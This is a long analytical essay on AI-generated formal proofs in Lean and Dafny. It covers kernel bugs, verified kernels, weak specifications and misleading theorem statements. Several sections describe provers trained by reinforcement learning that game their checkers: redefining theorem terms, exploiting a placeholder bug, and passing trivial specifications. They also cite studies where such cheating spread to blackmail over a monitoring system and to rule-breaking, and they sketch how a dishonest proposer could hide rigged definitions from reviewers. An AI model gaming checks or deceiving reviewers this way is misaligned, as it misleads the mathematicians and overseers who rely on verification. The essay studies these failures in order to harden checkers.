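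The current method of exporting proofs to external kernels does not scale to the largest developments, as de Moura (2026) concedes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. He calls for compact file formats and for checkers that recheck only what has changed.

But an exported proof can also be checked on another machine, with different software, after the proposer's code has stopped running. This advantage matters more when the proposer may be hostile. In the LCF design, which Paulson prefers, only the programming language's type system separates proof procedures from the kernel. The type system works well against mistakes, but a procedure that corrupted the program's memory could get around it, and there would be no stored proof for another checker to examine.

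### Kernels with consistency proofs

Carneiro lists three ways to prevent kernel bugs: testing, independent reimplementation and formal verification. Testing is the weakest of these against soundness bugs, which tend to occur in cases the developer never considered. Lean4lean, a second kernel, was meant to provide the other two. It can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, though it took 20% to 50% longer than the original kernel in Carneiro's tests. Because Lean4lean is written in Lean, which is also a language for proofs, Carneiro could begin to prove in Lean that it follows the rules of Lean's logic. That work uncovered one soundness bug in the official kernel. By July 2026, the proof did not yet cover inductive types, where the Collatz bug was. De Moura says that completing this part of the proof would have revealed the bug.

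In October 2026, Lean began to ship with con-leche, the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proved consistent. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The theorem states that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. A model interprets each type as a set and each proof as a member of the set for its statement. The set for False is empty, so con-leche can never accept a proof of False. This rules out every programming mistake of the kind Kumar exploited, provided the compiled program behaves as its source code specifies.

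Con-leche is also fast. It checks Mathlib in about 100 seconds with eight threads, using 0.69 times as many instructions as the official kernel.

The theorem assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent. Some assumption like this is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. Carneiro's earlier work on Lean's logic used the standard axioms of set theory plus the existence of certain very large sets, called inaccessible cardinals.

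Checking con-leche's proof with the official kernel was also somewhat circular, because a kernel bug could in principle have hidden an error in Claude's proof. This is unlikely to have happened by accident, since exploiting the bugs found that summer required metaprograms that sent malformed definitions directly to the kernel. Other kernels can also recheck the proof. But a person still has to read the theorem statement, because no kernel can determine whether it describes the right property.

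The compiler and runtime, which turn con-leche into a working program and support it while it runs, are a more practical concern. Either could have bugs that a proof about the source code does not cover. Kirancodes's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes feeding large numbers of test inputs to a verified data-compression program and finding a memory error in Lean's runtime. In September 2026, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, reported another runtime bug, in a function that extracts pieces of text. It allowed a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem to get blue check marks in the editor, although the kernel's own logic was not at fault. Trail of Bits found the bug while testing GPT-5.6 on code review.

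To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust. The resulting program, con-ron, has a proof that it follows the same checking algorithm. The proof assumes that Aeneas, a tool that represents Rust programs in Lean, does so faithfully. A false proof that got past both kernels would most likely need a bug in Lean's compiler or runtime and a matching one in Rust's, which de Moura considers very unlikely. This is a more targeted use of diversity than adding another hand-written kernel, because the two programs share an algorithm that has been proved sound and differ in the software underneath it. De Moura also expects the verification of lean4lean to be finished within months, which is valuable because lean4lean closely follows the official kernel's code.

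A new command, "lake check", exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox. Its "paranoid" mode runs the official kernel, nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron, plus a version of the official kernel that stops if it detects memory corruption. Agreement among them is strong evidence that a proof is valid, but it does not show that the theorem means what people think. Karazoupis (2026) got six kernel checks to accept a statement that only looked like the Goldbach conjecture in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*.

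Many published proofs have not gone through such checks. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with Lean code. A month later, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) pointed out that nobody had yet systematically run the tests that AI-generated Lean code requires.

### A wager on the next false proof

Max von Hippel, who works on cybersecurity and formal methods, has bet a colleague $256 that an AI-generated Lean proof will mislead experts within a year. The colleague, Thomas, writes and reviews metaprograms at the Mathlib Initiative. To win, von Hippel needs a flawed proof that appears to establish a significant result and passes Comparator. At least two experienced Lean programmers must examine and discuss the proof, and the flaw must go undetected for at least 48 hours. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtle error in the theorem statement.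 The loser donates the money to a charity the winner chooses.

Both of them expect more soundness bugs and expect AI systems to exploit them, but they disagree about whether people will notice. Von Hippel concedes that anyone who reviewed Kumar's proof, including Claude, could tell that it cheated. But he expects models to get better at hiding such tricks, partly because developers will train them against proof checkers, and such training tends to produce models that cheat. He also doubts that anyone can anticipate every route of attack. For instance, he can imagine an innocent-looking tactic corrupting memory in a similarly indirect way to the Rowhammer attack, in which a program repeatedly accesses some memory cells to change the contents of neighbouring ones.

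Thomas is counting on Lean's inspection tools. An exported proof is inert data, so experts can load it into a fresh copy of Lean and examine it in many ways without running the attacker's code. The elaborator rejects the Collatz proof's faulty definition if someone writes it out as ordinary source text, and inspecting the definition interactively in the editor also produces an error. A successful forgery would have to look normal under every such test. Metaprograms that interfere with Lean's usual checks also have to call distinctive functions, which a reviewer can often find with a text search.

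Thomas worries mainly about volume. Experts can audit a short proof line by line, but a small exploit would be much harder to find in a proof of 100 million lines. According to de Moura, one Lean repository already has more than 50 million lines.

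## Models trained by reinforcement learning against proof tools

Von Hippel argued in part that developers will train models against proof checkers. Many already do, because a proof checker can check every answer automatically and mostly reliably. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rewarded answers more likely. When a checking program computes the reward, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The checker's verdicts then influence what the proposer learns, as well as which proofs are accepted.

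### How a false acceptance becomes a habit

Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, describe a typical set-up. In each round of training, the model receives 256 theorems stated in Lean and writes 32 candidate proofs of each. A proof earns 1 if Lean verifies it and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), then compares each proof with the other attempts at the same theorem by computing its advantage,

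(r − m) / s,

where r is the proof's reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the 32 rewards. Proofs with a positive advantage become more likely, and the rest become less likely.

Suppose 31 attempts at a hard theorem fail and one wrong proof passes because of a flaw in the checker. Then m is 1/32 and s is about 0.174, so the wrong proof gets an advantage of about 5.6 and each failure gets about −0.18. If 16 of the 32 attempts at an easier theorem are correct, each correct proof gets an advantage of only 1. Training therefore reinforces a false acceptance most strongly on theorems that the model cannot prove.

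Reinforcement learning can teach a model to exploit a flaw in the checker even if the model does not understand the checker or intend to deceive anyone. An exploit that turns up by chance in one attempt out of a thousand will occur about eight times in a round of 8,192 proofs. The algorithm rewards each occurrence, which makes similar proofs more likely in the next round, where they are rewarded again. Before training, the model's wrong proofs are wrong in many unrelated ways, and few of them happen to exploit the flaw. Training increases the share that do. The same training is harmless if the checker is sound. An ICE learner starts afresh with each program, so if it happens to exploit a bug in its teacher, later searches are unaffected.

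Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, isolated this effect without a language model. A simple learner chose among fixed templates for answering arithmetic problems, using only rewards from a faulty checker that took the first number in an answer as the conclusion. The average reward reached 0.97, but a stricter checker accepted only 17% of the answers. When the stricter checker supplied the reward, 91% of the answers were correct. Ray planted the bug and included templates that exploited it, so the experiment shows how easily a learner can find an available exploit through reward feedback, but not how often a language model would devise one.

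### An editable context in LongCat-Flash-Prover

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, saw the same thing happen in a 560-billion-parameter model they developed at the technology company Meituan and released in March 2026. Around the 80th step of reinforcement learning, the share of its proofs that passed jumped. They investigated and found that the model was cheating.

The developers' pipeline checked that Lean compiled the file and that the target theorem still had its original wording. The model could edit everything else in the file, because long proofs need helper lemmas and definitions. But the surrounding text can affect what a theorem means, and even whether Lean checks it. For example, a file may state "x is never 700" word for word after an earlier line has changed what one of the terms refers to. They identified nine patterns of cheating. Some changed the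 meaning of the statement, others added assumptions that made it trivial, and the rest stopped Lean from properly checking part of the file.

The fault was in the scripts around the kernel, not in the kernel itself. The scripts accepted a successful compilation as proof of the original theorem without confirming that Lean had checked that theorem. Comparator, described in the previous section, prevents this kind of error.

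The developers wrote a parser that converts each file into a syntax tree, compares it with the original problem and rejects signs of cheating. They added this check to the reward and resumed training from step 80. They then tested a model trained with the old reward and one trained with the repaired reward on 1,024 training problems:

| Proofs that pass | Old reward, step 100 | Repaired reward, step 96 |
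|---|---|---|
| Compilation | 1,003 | 715 |
| Compilation and the wording check | 999 | 702 |
| Both of these and the new check | 286 | 499 |

The old checks passed 97.6% of the cheating model's proofs, but the new one passed only 27.9%. The retrained model reached 48.7%, so cheating had also led the model to produce fewer real proofs.

Even so, 203 of the retrained model's proofs passed the old checks but failed the new one. The surge had begun by about step 80, so the model had probably already learned some of the cheats when training resumed, and sixteen more steps did not remove them. Some of the 203 may also be legitimate proofs that happened to use a forbidden construct. Because the developers designed the new check around cheats they had already seen, a new kind of cheat could still pass it.

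### Open goals in DeepSeek-Prover-V2

The surge alerted LongCat's developers, but an exploit that works on only a few problems may go unnoticed. The 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 sometimes wrote proofs that compiled although part of the theorem remained unproved. Lean fills an unproved goal with a placeholder, which it treats as an axiom that can prove anything. It normally prints a warning, but under unusual conditions one of its proof-search commands left a placeholder without one. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, report that at least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. They say the bug was in Lean's front end, which processes the source text, and that version 4.20.0 fixed it.

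*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Bodla and Yang, August 2026) audits the 7-billion-parameter model. Bodla and Yang ran the model, without further training, on PutnamBench, a set of 659 university competition problems. They used Lean 4.15.0, which still had the bug. The usual script accepts a proof if it compiles and its text contains no placeholder. Bodla and Yang also had Lean list the axioms behind every theorem that compiled, and rejected any theorem that depended on the placeholder. Besides plain sampling, they tried a tree search, which splits a problem into steps and makes more attempts at plans whose proofs compile.

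| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before the axiom check | Solved after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Plain sampling | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

With plain sampling, quadrupling the number of attempts appeared to solve five more problems but actually solved only one more. Best-of-N sampling carries this risk when the checker is imperfect. At 128 attempts, false proofs made up about 43% of the apparent solutions with tree search and 44% without it, although tree search might be expected to make the problem worse because it steers toward whatever compiles. Bodla and Yang do not blame the search for the false proofs.

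The fault was again outside the kernel, in a front-end bug and in scripts that relied on a warning that did not appear. Lean had recorded the dependence on the placeholder, and one more command was enough to reveal it.

It is less certain how the model learned to exploit the bug. Ren and colleagues ran their experiments on Lean 4.9.0, which had the bug, so the reward probably reinforced exploiting it. In the audit, the same axiom check found no false proofs from Goedel-Prover-V2 or Kimina-Prover, whose projects also used reinforcement learning with Lean's verdicts. That gives some reason to doubt the "any" in Ammanamanchi and colleagues' conclusion that provers trained this way "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". A model has to find a loophole by chance before the reward can reinforce its use, and not every model does.

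### Weak specifications in Dafny

In the master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained models to write programs in Dafny. For each task, the model had to write code that Dafny could verify against a given specification. The reward was 1 for a verified program, 0.1 for a program that compiled but failed verification, and 0 for anything else. Programs that altered the specification or switched off verification also received 0. Tan trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 618 tasks and tested it on another 265. The average reward on the test tasks rose from 2.2% of the maximum to 58.1%.

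Tan then examined logged programs for five of the test tasks and found that they had become short and repetitive. One specification required only that the result not be negative, so a program that always returned 0 passed. Another contained a helper function that computed the required answer, and the model simply called it.

Here the verifier and the scripts both worked, and the fault was in the specifications. The first example is worse, because the program is wrong and was accepted through a specification gap. The second program returns the right answer, so a user would have no reason to complain, but a model learns little about programming from tasks that give away the solution.

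Such tasks have a disproportionate influence on training. If all eight attempts at a task earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from it. Leaving partial credit aside, if each attempt passes with probability p, the chance of a mixed result is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

This is 0.8% for a hard task with p = 0.001 and 94% for a task with a shortcut that the model finds 30% of the time. So early in training, the model learns mostly from the tasks with shortcuts.

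Five tasks are too few to establish how much of the rise to 58.1% came from shortcuts, but Tan's next experiment provides more evidence. Claude Opus 4.5 rated 2,334 tasks from a broader collection on how faithfully the specification matched the informal description, how much of the solution it gave away, and how hard the task was. Tan kept 1,149. The average reward on held-out tasks now peaked at 24.7% and ended at 9.7%. Some of the drop from the earlier experiment may reflect harder tasks, since the filter also removed the easiest ones.

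In a further run on the filtered tasks, Tan switched to a 30-billion-parameter model and let it read Dafny's error messages and make up to four attempts. With four attempts, its pass rate was 5.4% before training and 31.1% afterwards. Most of the improvement was in first attempts, and in 320 logged test runs the model repaired a failed program only three times. The 31.1% is not directly comparable with the earlier 9.7%, which was a smaller model's average reward for a single attempt, including partial credit. Tan warns that the difference is not a clean estimate of the effect of the feedback.

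### Whether the habit spreads

A prover that has learned to exploit Lean wastes its developers' time and may mislead mathematicians. It would be more dangerous if the training also taught it to cheat or resist oversight elsewhere. The best evidence on whether this happens comes from models trained on other tasks.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that it could pass only by cheating. The prompt hinted at ways to cheat. As the model learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in unrelated scenarios, including one where it could blackmail someone to stop the introduction of a monitoring system and another where it could frame a colleague for misconduct. Training on a version without the loopholes did not have this effect. Neither did training with a prompt that described the cheating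 as acceptable, although Jose and Stastny note that another team found no measurable benefit from such prompts.

In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter model tasks with explicit rules, such as a limit on the use of an outside service. In one experiment, breaking the rules earned more reward than any permitted strategy in a quarter of the training tasks. After 128 updates, the model broke the rules for more reward in 97.9% of its attempts at one type of task. Training also led to violations on tasks where the original model had never broken the rules. A penalty for violations worked well when Shen included it from the start, but it only partly reversed violations the model had already learned.

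These results may not apply to provers. Shen's model broke rules that its instructions spelled out, and Jose and Stastny's prompts pointed to the loopholes. Redefining the terms of a theorem resembles this kind of cheating, but a model that satisfies a weak Dafny specification breaks no formal rule. Bodla and Yang found that DeepSeek-Prover-V2's trick never succeeded on two sets of physics problems in Lean, so the trick was fairly narrow, but this doesn't show how the model would behave outside theorem proving.

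### Auditing the checker before training

Training will push a model toward wrong answers that the checker accepts, so developers can look for such answers first. Ray generates wrong answers of many known kinds, runs them through both a lenient and a strict checker, and inspects the ones that only the lenient checker accepts. Each of these points to a missing test. One faulty arithmetic checker accepted 83% of the wrong answers. Requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced this to 23%, and a stricter comparison of numbers reduced it to zero on the test cases. The open-source checker math-verify accepted 10 of 60 answers that were wrong by Ray's strict standard.

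*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) examined whether such an audit can predict what training will do. In its task, a program allows or blocks requests according to ten features, and a model must explain each decision by naming the features responsible. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so the researchers could calculate exactly which features mattered. They built several flawed checkers and measured, before training, how often each preferred the worse of two explanations and whether it tended to score too high or too low.

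One flawed checker tested only whether the named features were sufficient to determine the decision, so it did not penalize naming irrelevant ones. It ranked the worse explanation higher 21% of the time, and its scores were too high. After 150 steps of training against this checker, the model had learned to pad its explanations. It scored 0.940 by this checker, but its true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training against the exact checker raised the true score to 0.871.

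Another checker tested only whether the decision was right, and ranked explanations no better than chance. This did not lead to padding. Almost every answer passed, so the model had nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps. Arunkumar and colleagues recommend a short pilot run alongside the audit because it can reveal this problem. A third checker could not distinguish some related features, but it seldom ranked explanations wrongly and did no harm.

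Overall, errors in the model's favour did more damage than errors against it, as one would expect if soundness matters more than completeness. The generous checker lowered the true score relative to exact training in all ten repeat runs, but the size of the drop varied, and the researchers could not explain why. The models were small and the task was narrow, but within those limits the audit predicted the kind of failure, though not its severity.

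A simple audit could have exposed all three problems with proof tools. Submitting a file that redefined a term in the theorem would have exposed the problem with LongCat. An axiom check would have caught DeepSeek-Prover-V2's open goals if someone had run it on the model's proofs or on known problem cases. For Dafny, developers could test every specification with programs that return a constant and discard the tasks where one passes. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend patched versions of Lean, a check of the axioms, and the strictest available verification in the training reward.

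An audit still searches much less than training does. Tan's first run alone made about 200,000 calls to the verifier. Developers therefore also need to run a stricter check on samples during training. The reward alone can be misleading, since Tan's rising curve looked like ordinary progress, even though LongCat's sudden surge looked suspicious.

### How far hardening can go

One could take these cases as an argument for proof tools. None of them required a kernel bug, though the false Collatz disproof shows that kernels do have bugs. Lean has an exact definition of a valid proof, so a stricter checker can re-examine saved proofs long after a training run. Human ratings and another model's opinion offer no comparable standard, so a proof tool is easier to harden than most other sources of reward.

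The repairs also kept working in the reported runs. LongCat's pass rate did not surge again, and training with the repaired reward still produced a strong prover. The model solved 41.5% of PutnamBench, far more than the other openly available provers in its comparison, with at most 118 attempts per problem. But the published test for cheating covers only the first sixteen steps after the repair. Bodla and Yang did not retrain DeepSeek-Prover-V2, so their audit shows that the axiom check catches this trick, but not what a model would learn if trained against that check.

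A stricter verifier would have made no difference in Tan's first run, because the programs met their specifications. The only fix was to choose better tasks. Tan chose them using a language model's ratings, and deliberately kept some specifications that gave away part of the answer.

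## Correct proofs of statements nobody intended

The specification gap in Tan's Dafny tasks also occurs in published mathematics, where someone has to judge whether a formal statement means what people intended.

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n above 2. Xena, a blog about mathematics in Lean, shows how easily a Lean user could get this wrong by writing

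for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a definition because a false statement can be well formed.

An error like this tends to be noticed, because a sound kernel rejects every attempted proof of a false statement. Errors that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. The imitation Goldbach conjecture by Karazoupis contains one. The real conjecture implies that every even number n from 6 upward is the sum of two odd primes p and q. The imitation requires (p + q) − n = 0 instead of p + q = n. These equations are equivalent in ordinary arithmetic, but subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at 0, so the imitation only requires p + q to be no larger than n. The proof uses 3 and 3 for every n. For n = 20, Lean computes 6 − 20 as 0 and the condition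 holds. The statement uses only Lean's standard arithmetic and its standard definition of a prime, and it is true, so all six kernel checks were right to accept the proof.

### The OpenAI release and the cost of reading a statement

Among the 722 papers in OpenAI's October release, Xena counted about 290 with Lean code, or roughly 40%, though the same post elsewhere gives 45%. In about 38 of these, the Lean code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, and seems, according to Xena, to have published before some of the formalisations were complete. One of the 38 papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. Its Lean code proves the paper's Corollary 5.4, which is impressive in itself but is not the conjecture.

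Roughly one in eight of the papers that came with Lean code had not been checked in Lean. For many of the others, nobody had yet compared the paper's statement with the Lean statement, though Xena saw no reason to expect a mismatch.

How much work it takes to compare a formal statement with the intended one depends on the definitions behind them, not on the length of the proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a proof with 29,500 intermediate theorems, and Xena needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory to compile it. But the theorem's statement involves only whole numbers, addition and powers, all of which Mathlib defines, so a mathematician who knows Lean can check it at a glance.

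The statement of the classification of finite simple groups is much harder to read. These groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the theorem states that each one either belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof. Mathlib does not yet define most of the sporadic groups, so the statement relies on Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. The file containing the statement imports more than 250,000 lines of code. Xena considers about 5,600 of them crucial because they contain the relevant definitions, and reports not having met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully. For the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, a proposed Lean statement alone takes over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib.

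According to Xena, the best evidence that Axiom's statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable for honest mistakes. If one definition described the wrong group, the right group would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and the proof would have failed. But a proof cannot expose a definition that is too broad. If every finite simple group fitted one entry on the list, the theorem would be trivial. Nothing suggests that Tau Ceti contains such a definition, and a careful author is unlikely to write one by accident, but a dishonest proposer might write one deliberately and hide it in 5,600 lines.

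### The Navier-Stokes dispute

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. OpenAI announced a proof that a smooth flow obeying them can develop a singularity in finite time, and published both a paper and a Lean proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that the Lean proof gives no assurance that the argument in OpenAI's paper is correct.

They begin with a simple case, the claim that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is at least 0 whenever x ≥ −1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, which factored p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. The model found the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid Lean proof. Lean correctly accepted that proof, but the one they had submitted was still wrong.

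The Navier-Stokes examples are subtler. One lemma in OpenAI's paper bounds the derivatives, up to order m, of the solution to an auxiliary equation with input F. The paper's bound uses derivatives of F up to order m + 4, while the closest Lean theorem uses derivatives up to order m + 5. The Lean version is weaker because it assumes more. The paper and the Lean proof also differ in how they show that two solutions with the same data must be equal. The paper bounds a term involving the pressure using a cited result. The Lean proof instead uses a longer argument from simpler facts and obtains a different bound.

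Bastounis and colleagues attribute this to the way AI systems write such proofs. The system uses the prose as a guide and revises its Lean code until Lean accepts it. Lean never compares the code's argument with the prose argument. If the prose contains an error, a faithful translation will fail, so the system has to depart from the prose to succeed.

They also prove a theorem about translation in general. Suppose a textbook takes a polynomial p with whole-number coefficients and defines N as the smallest natural number n for which

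p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. It then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark only makes sense if N exists. If the equation has a solution for every n, the textbook has defined nothing, and a faithful translator should refuse to translate it.

When k is at least 9, no algorithm can decide for every polynomial whether N exists. The work that settled Hilbert's tenth problem implies that, for any computer program, one can construct a polynomial such that the equation for n has a solution exactly when the program halts on input n. N then exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input. Even a device that solved the halting problem could not decide this in every case, because it could settle whether the program halts on any one input, but there are infinitely many inputs. Definitions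 with more alternations of "for all" and "there exists" lead to still harder problems, without limit.

Lean does not report an error when N does not exist. For p = x₁ + x₂ − n, setting x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 always gives a solution, so there is no N. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function gets N = 0 and r = 1, and Lean confirms the algebra.

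The theorem limits any translator that must always either translate a text faithfully or correctly report that it has no faithful translation. A translator that may also answer "I don't know" is not subject to this limit. It could, for instance, leave N unused until someone had proved that N exists. This would leave some meaningful texts untranslated, much as an incomplete verifier fails to verify some true claims. Bastounis and colleagues say that a translator must report that it cannot settle many cases. The theorem also does not make any particular text hard to translate. It does not explain the mismatches in the Navier-Stokes proof, which arose because the AI system was free to change the argument.

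One can reply to their examples that if the formal statement is faithful and Lean has checked a proof of it, the theorem is proved, whatever the prose contains. Bastounis and colleagues accept this. They write that the Lean code "merely tells us that the theorem is correct", and they do not claim that OpenAI's prose proof is wrong.

The prose still matters to people who want more than the final result. A mathematician who cited the paper's lemma with m + 4 derivatives would be relying on a claim that the corresponding Lean theorem does not prove. Mathematicians also read proofs for ideas they can use elsewhere, and few will look for them in the Lean code. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman accepts results checked in Lean but calls this an appeal to authority, since he has not convinced himself that they are true. These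 are good reasons to review the paper, but they don't cast doubt on the theorem.

Confidence in the theorem depends on whether OpenAI's Lean statement expresses the problem mathematicians posed. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a prize for proving any one of four alternatives about the Navier–Stokes equations. OpenAI's result concerns the two in which solutions break down. Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation* gives Lean statements of all four, written separately from OpenAI's proof. If Comparator used one of these as its trusted statement, the prover would have no influence over what it had to prove.

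The reply also fails when the statements themselves are mistranslated. In spring 2026, Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Bastounis and colleagues recount that Lean users soon disputed this. Meta's paper claimed that 56% of the target statements in one of the books had been formalised, but Jack McCarthy could not find any without a fatal error. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness, but mostly with other AI systems.

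### What the proofs of software cover

Software often has no agreed statement to translate. A proof is also usually about a formal model of the program, which may differ from the program itself. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example of each problem.

One team had Claude write a specification of the method that the database Etcd uses to keep its copies in agreement. Claude returned essentially the specification printed in the appendix of the paper that introduced the method. It passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading AI models, such specifications scored near 100% on syntax and about 46% on agreement with the real program. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, recommend translating code by fixed rules. It takes less work to run the specification and the program on the same inputs and compare the results, which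 catches some of the errors.

The other example is a faulty specification. Researchers gave an AI translator the false step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the correct value is 45). The translator declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and an impossible assumption implies anything, so the false step became a provable theorem.

A specification can also be true, useful and incomplete. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a Lean version of the data-compression library zlib, together with proofs that it works. One of the main theorems is that for any data smaller than one gigabyte,

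decompress(compress(data)) = data.

This round-trip theorem is weak on its own. If it were the only requirement, a dishonest proposer could satisfy it by submitting two functions that return their input unchanged. lean-zip also has further proofs about the compression method.

kirancodes removed the theorems and documentation from lean-zip and had Claude search the remaining code for bugs. Claude used fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs. In more than 105 million runs, it found two bugs. The first was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives. A 156-byte file could claim to contain several exabytes of data, and the program would try to reserve that much memory and crash. No theorem covered this part of the code, so the fault was an omission in the specification.

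The second bug was the memory error in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps around to 23, and the program may write far more data than the reserved space can hold. No specification of lean-zip could have prevented this, because the runtime is part of the trusted base. The verified code had no memory errors in any of the runs.

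Symbolic Software (2026) reports a similar case in which a bug in a lower-level component caused a formally verified cryptographic library to produce wrong outputs. The library's developers said the bug was in that component, not in the library. Symbolic Software, a critic of the developers, calls this technically accurate but misleading, since users got corrupted results either way.

The largest project of this kind so far proved a narrow property of many programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with the company Theorem on 123 open-source libraries, all from Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which fuzzes widely used software. Each library came with fuzz tests, small programs that pass input data to some of its functions. Claude proved that these programs always exit normally, within the limits that EconoTimes' *Anthropic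 Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out:

| What the proofs cover | What they leave out |
|---|---|
| 239 fuzz-test entry points | Code that these tests never reach |
| Every input under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Code compiled for RISC-V processors | The same library compiled for other processors |
| A formal model of RISC-V and Linux | Differences between the model and a real machine |
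| No crashes, memory-safety errors or failed assertions | Wrong results |

These proofs are far stronger than fuzzing. They are also about the compiled code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. They total 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026).

A program that provably never crashes can still be useless. A file reader could skip every second record, or ignore its input entirely, without ever crashing. A no-crash proof does not rule out what Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls "logic bugs", behaviour that breaks the implicit rules of how a program should work. The paper notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

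OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the project automatically converted existing fuzz tests into formal specifications, which has the great advantage that Claude did not choose what to prove. But Claude also prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs, and someone needs to review those, because a proposer that may edit the program can always prevent a crash by deleting the feature that causes it. In a separate proof, Claude showed that the Linux kernel's version of zlib conforms to RFC 1950, a published standard for the data format. This specification is richer, and engineers had agreed on it long before.

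### Ways to test a statement

People can write the top-level statement themselves before the proposer starts work, and use Comparator to confirm that it stays the same, so that the proposer cannot weaken the goal. This takes more effort than it may seem. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that preparing a formalised paper's definitions and theorem statements for human audit was harder than writing the proofs. Most of the time went into revising Claude's definitions until people could read them easily. People also make mistakes, and a capable proposer may find the easy proof that a mistake allows, as models trained against weak specifications did. If a human-written statement uses the proposer's definitions, the proposer still controls what the statement means.

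Some developers leave the review to a language model. In *LeanFlow* (Milikić, Guilloud and colleagues, 2026), a model compares each Lean statement with the source document and either approves it or sends it back for redrafting. The system then locks the approved statements and looks for proofs. Locking prevents a later step from weakening a statement that turns out to be hard to prove, but it also preserves any error the reviewer missed. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which model judges missed a quarter of the faults in specifications written by language models. A proposer trying to deceive the reviewer would probably get more faults past it.

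Limiting new definitions helps by giving people less to read. A statement built entirely from Mathlib's definitions leaves a proposer little room to hide anything. But Karazoupis used only standard definitions, so someone still has to read the statement and know that Lean's subtraction stops at 0. The limit is also impractical where Mathlib lacks the necessary concepts, as with the sporadic groups.

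Tests on known cases catch many errors with little effort. Setting a, b and c to 0 exposes the faulty version of Fermat's theorem, and n = 20 exposes the imitation Goldbach conjecture. When Karazoupis tested the pair 3 and 3 on 999,998 even numbers, it had the right sum only for n = 6. But a proposer that writes the definitions can design them to pass such tests. It could define "p and q work for n" to require p + q = n when n is below ten million, and only p + q ≤ n otherwise. This definition would pass a test on the first million even numbers, and the proposer could still prove the statement by checking the smaller cases by computation and using 3 and 3 for the rest.

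A proof of an expected property covers every case, so this trick fails against it. People could require the proposer to prove that whenever p and q work for n, p + q = n. No proof exists under the rigged definition, because 3 and 3 work for every even number above ten million. The same method could replace much of the reading in the classification of finite simple groups. The smallest sporadic group, M₁₁, has 7,920 elements and is the only simple group of that size. If the proposer proves that its version of M₁₁ is simple and has 7,920 elements, the definition is right, however obscure the code. Mathlib already defines "simple" and the size of a group, so the proposer cannot influence the property itself.

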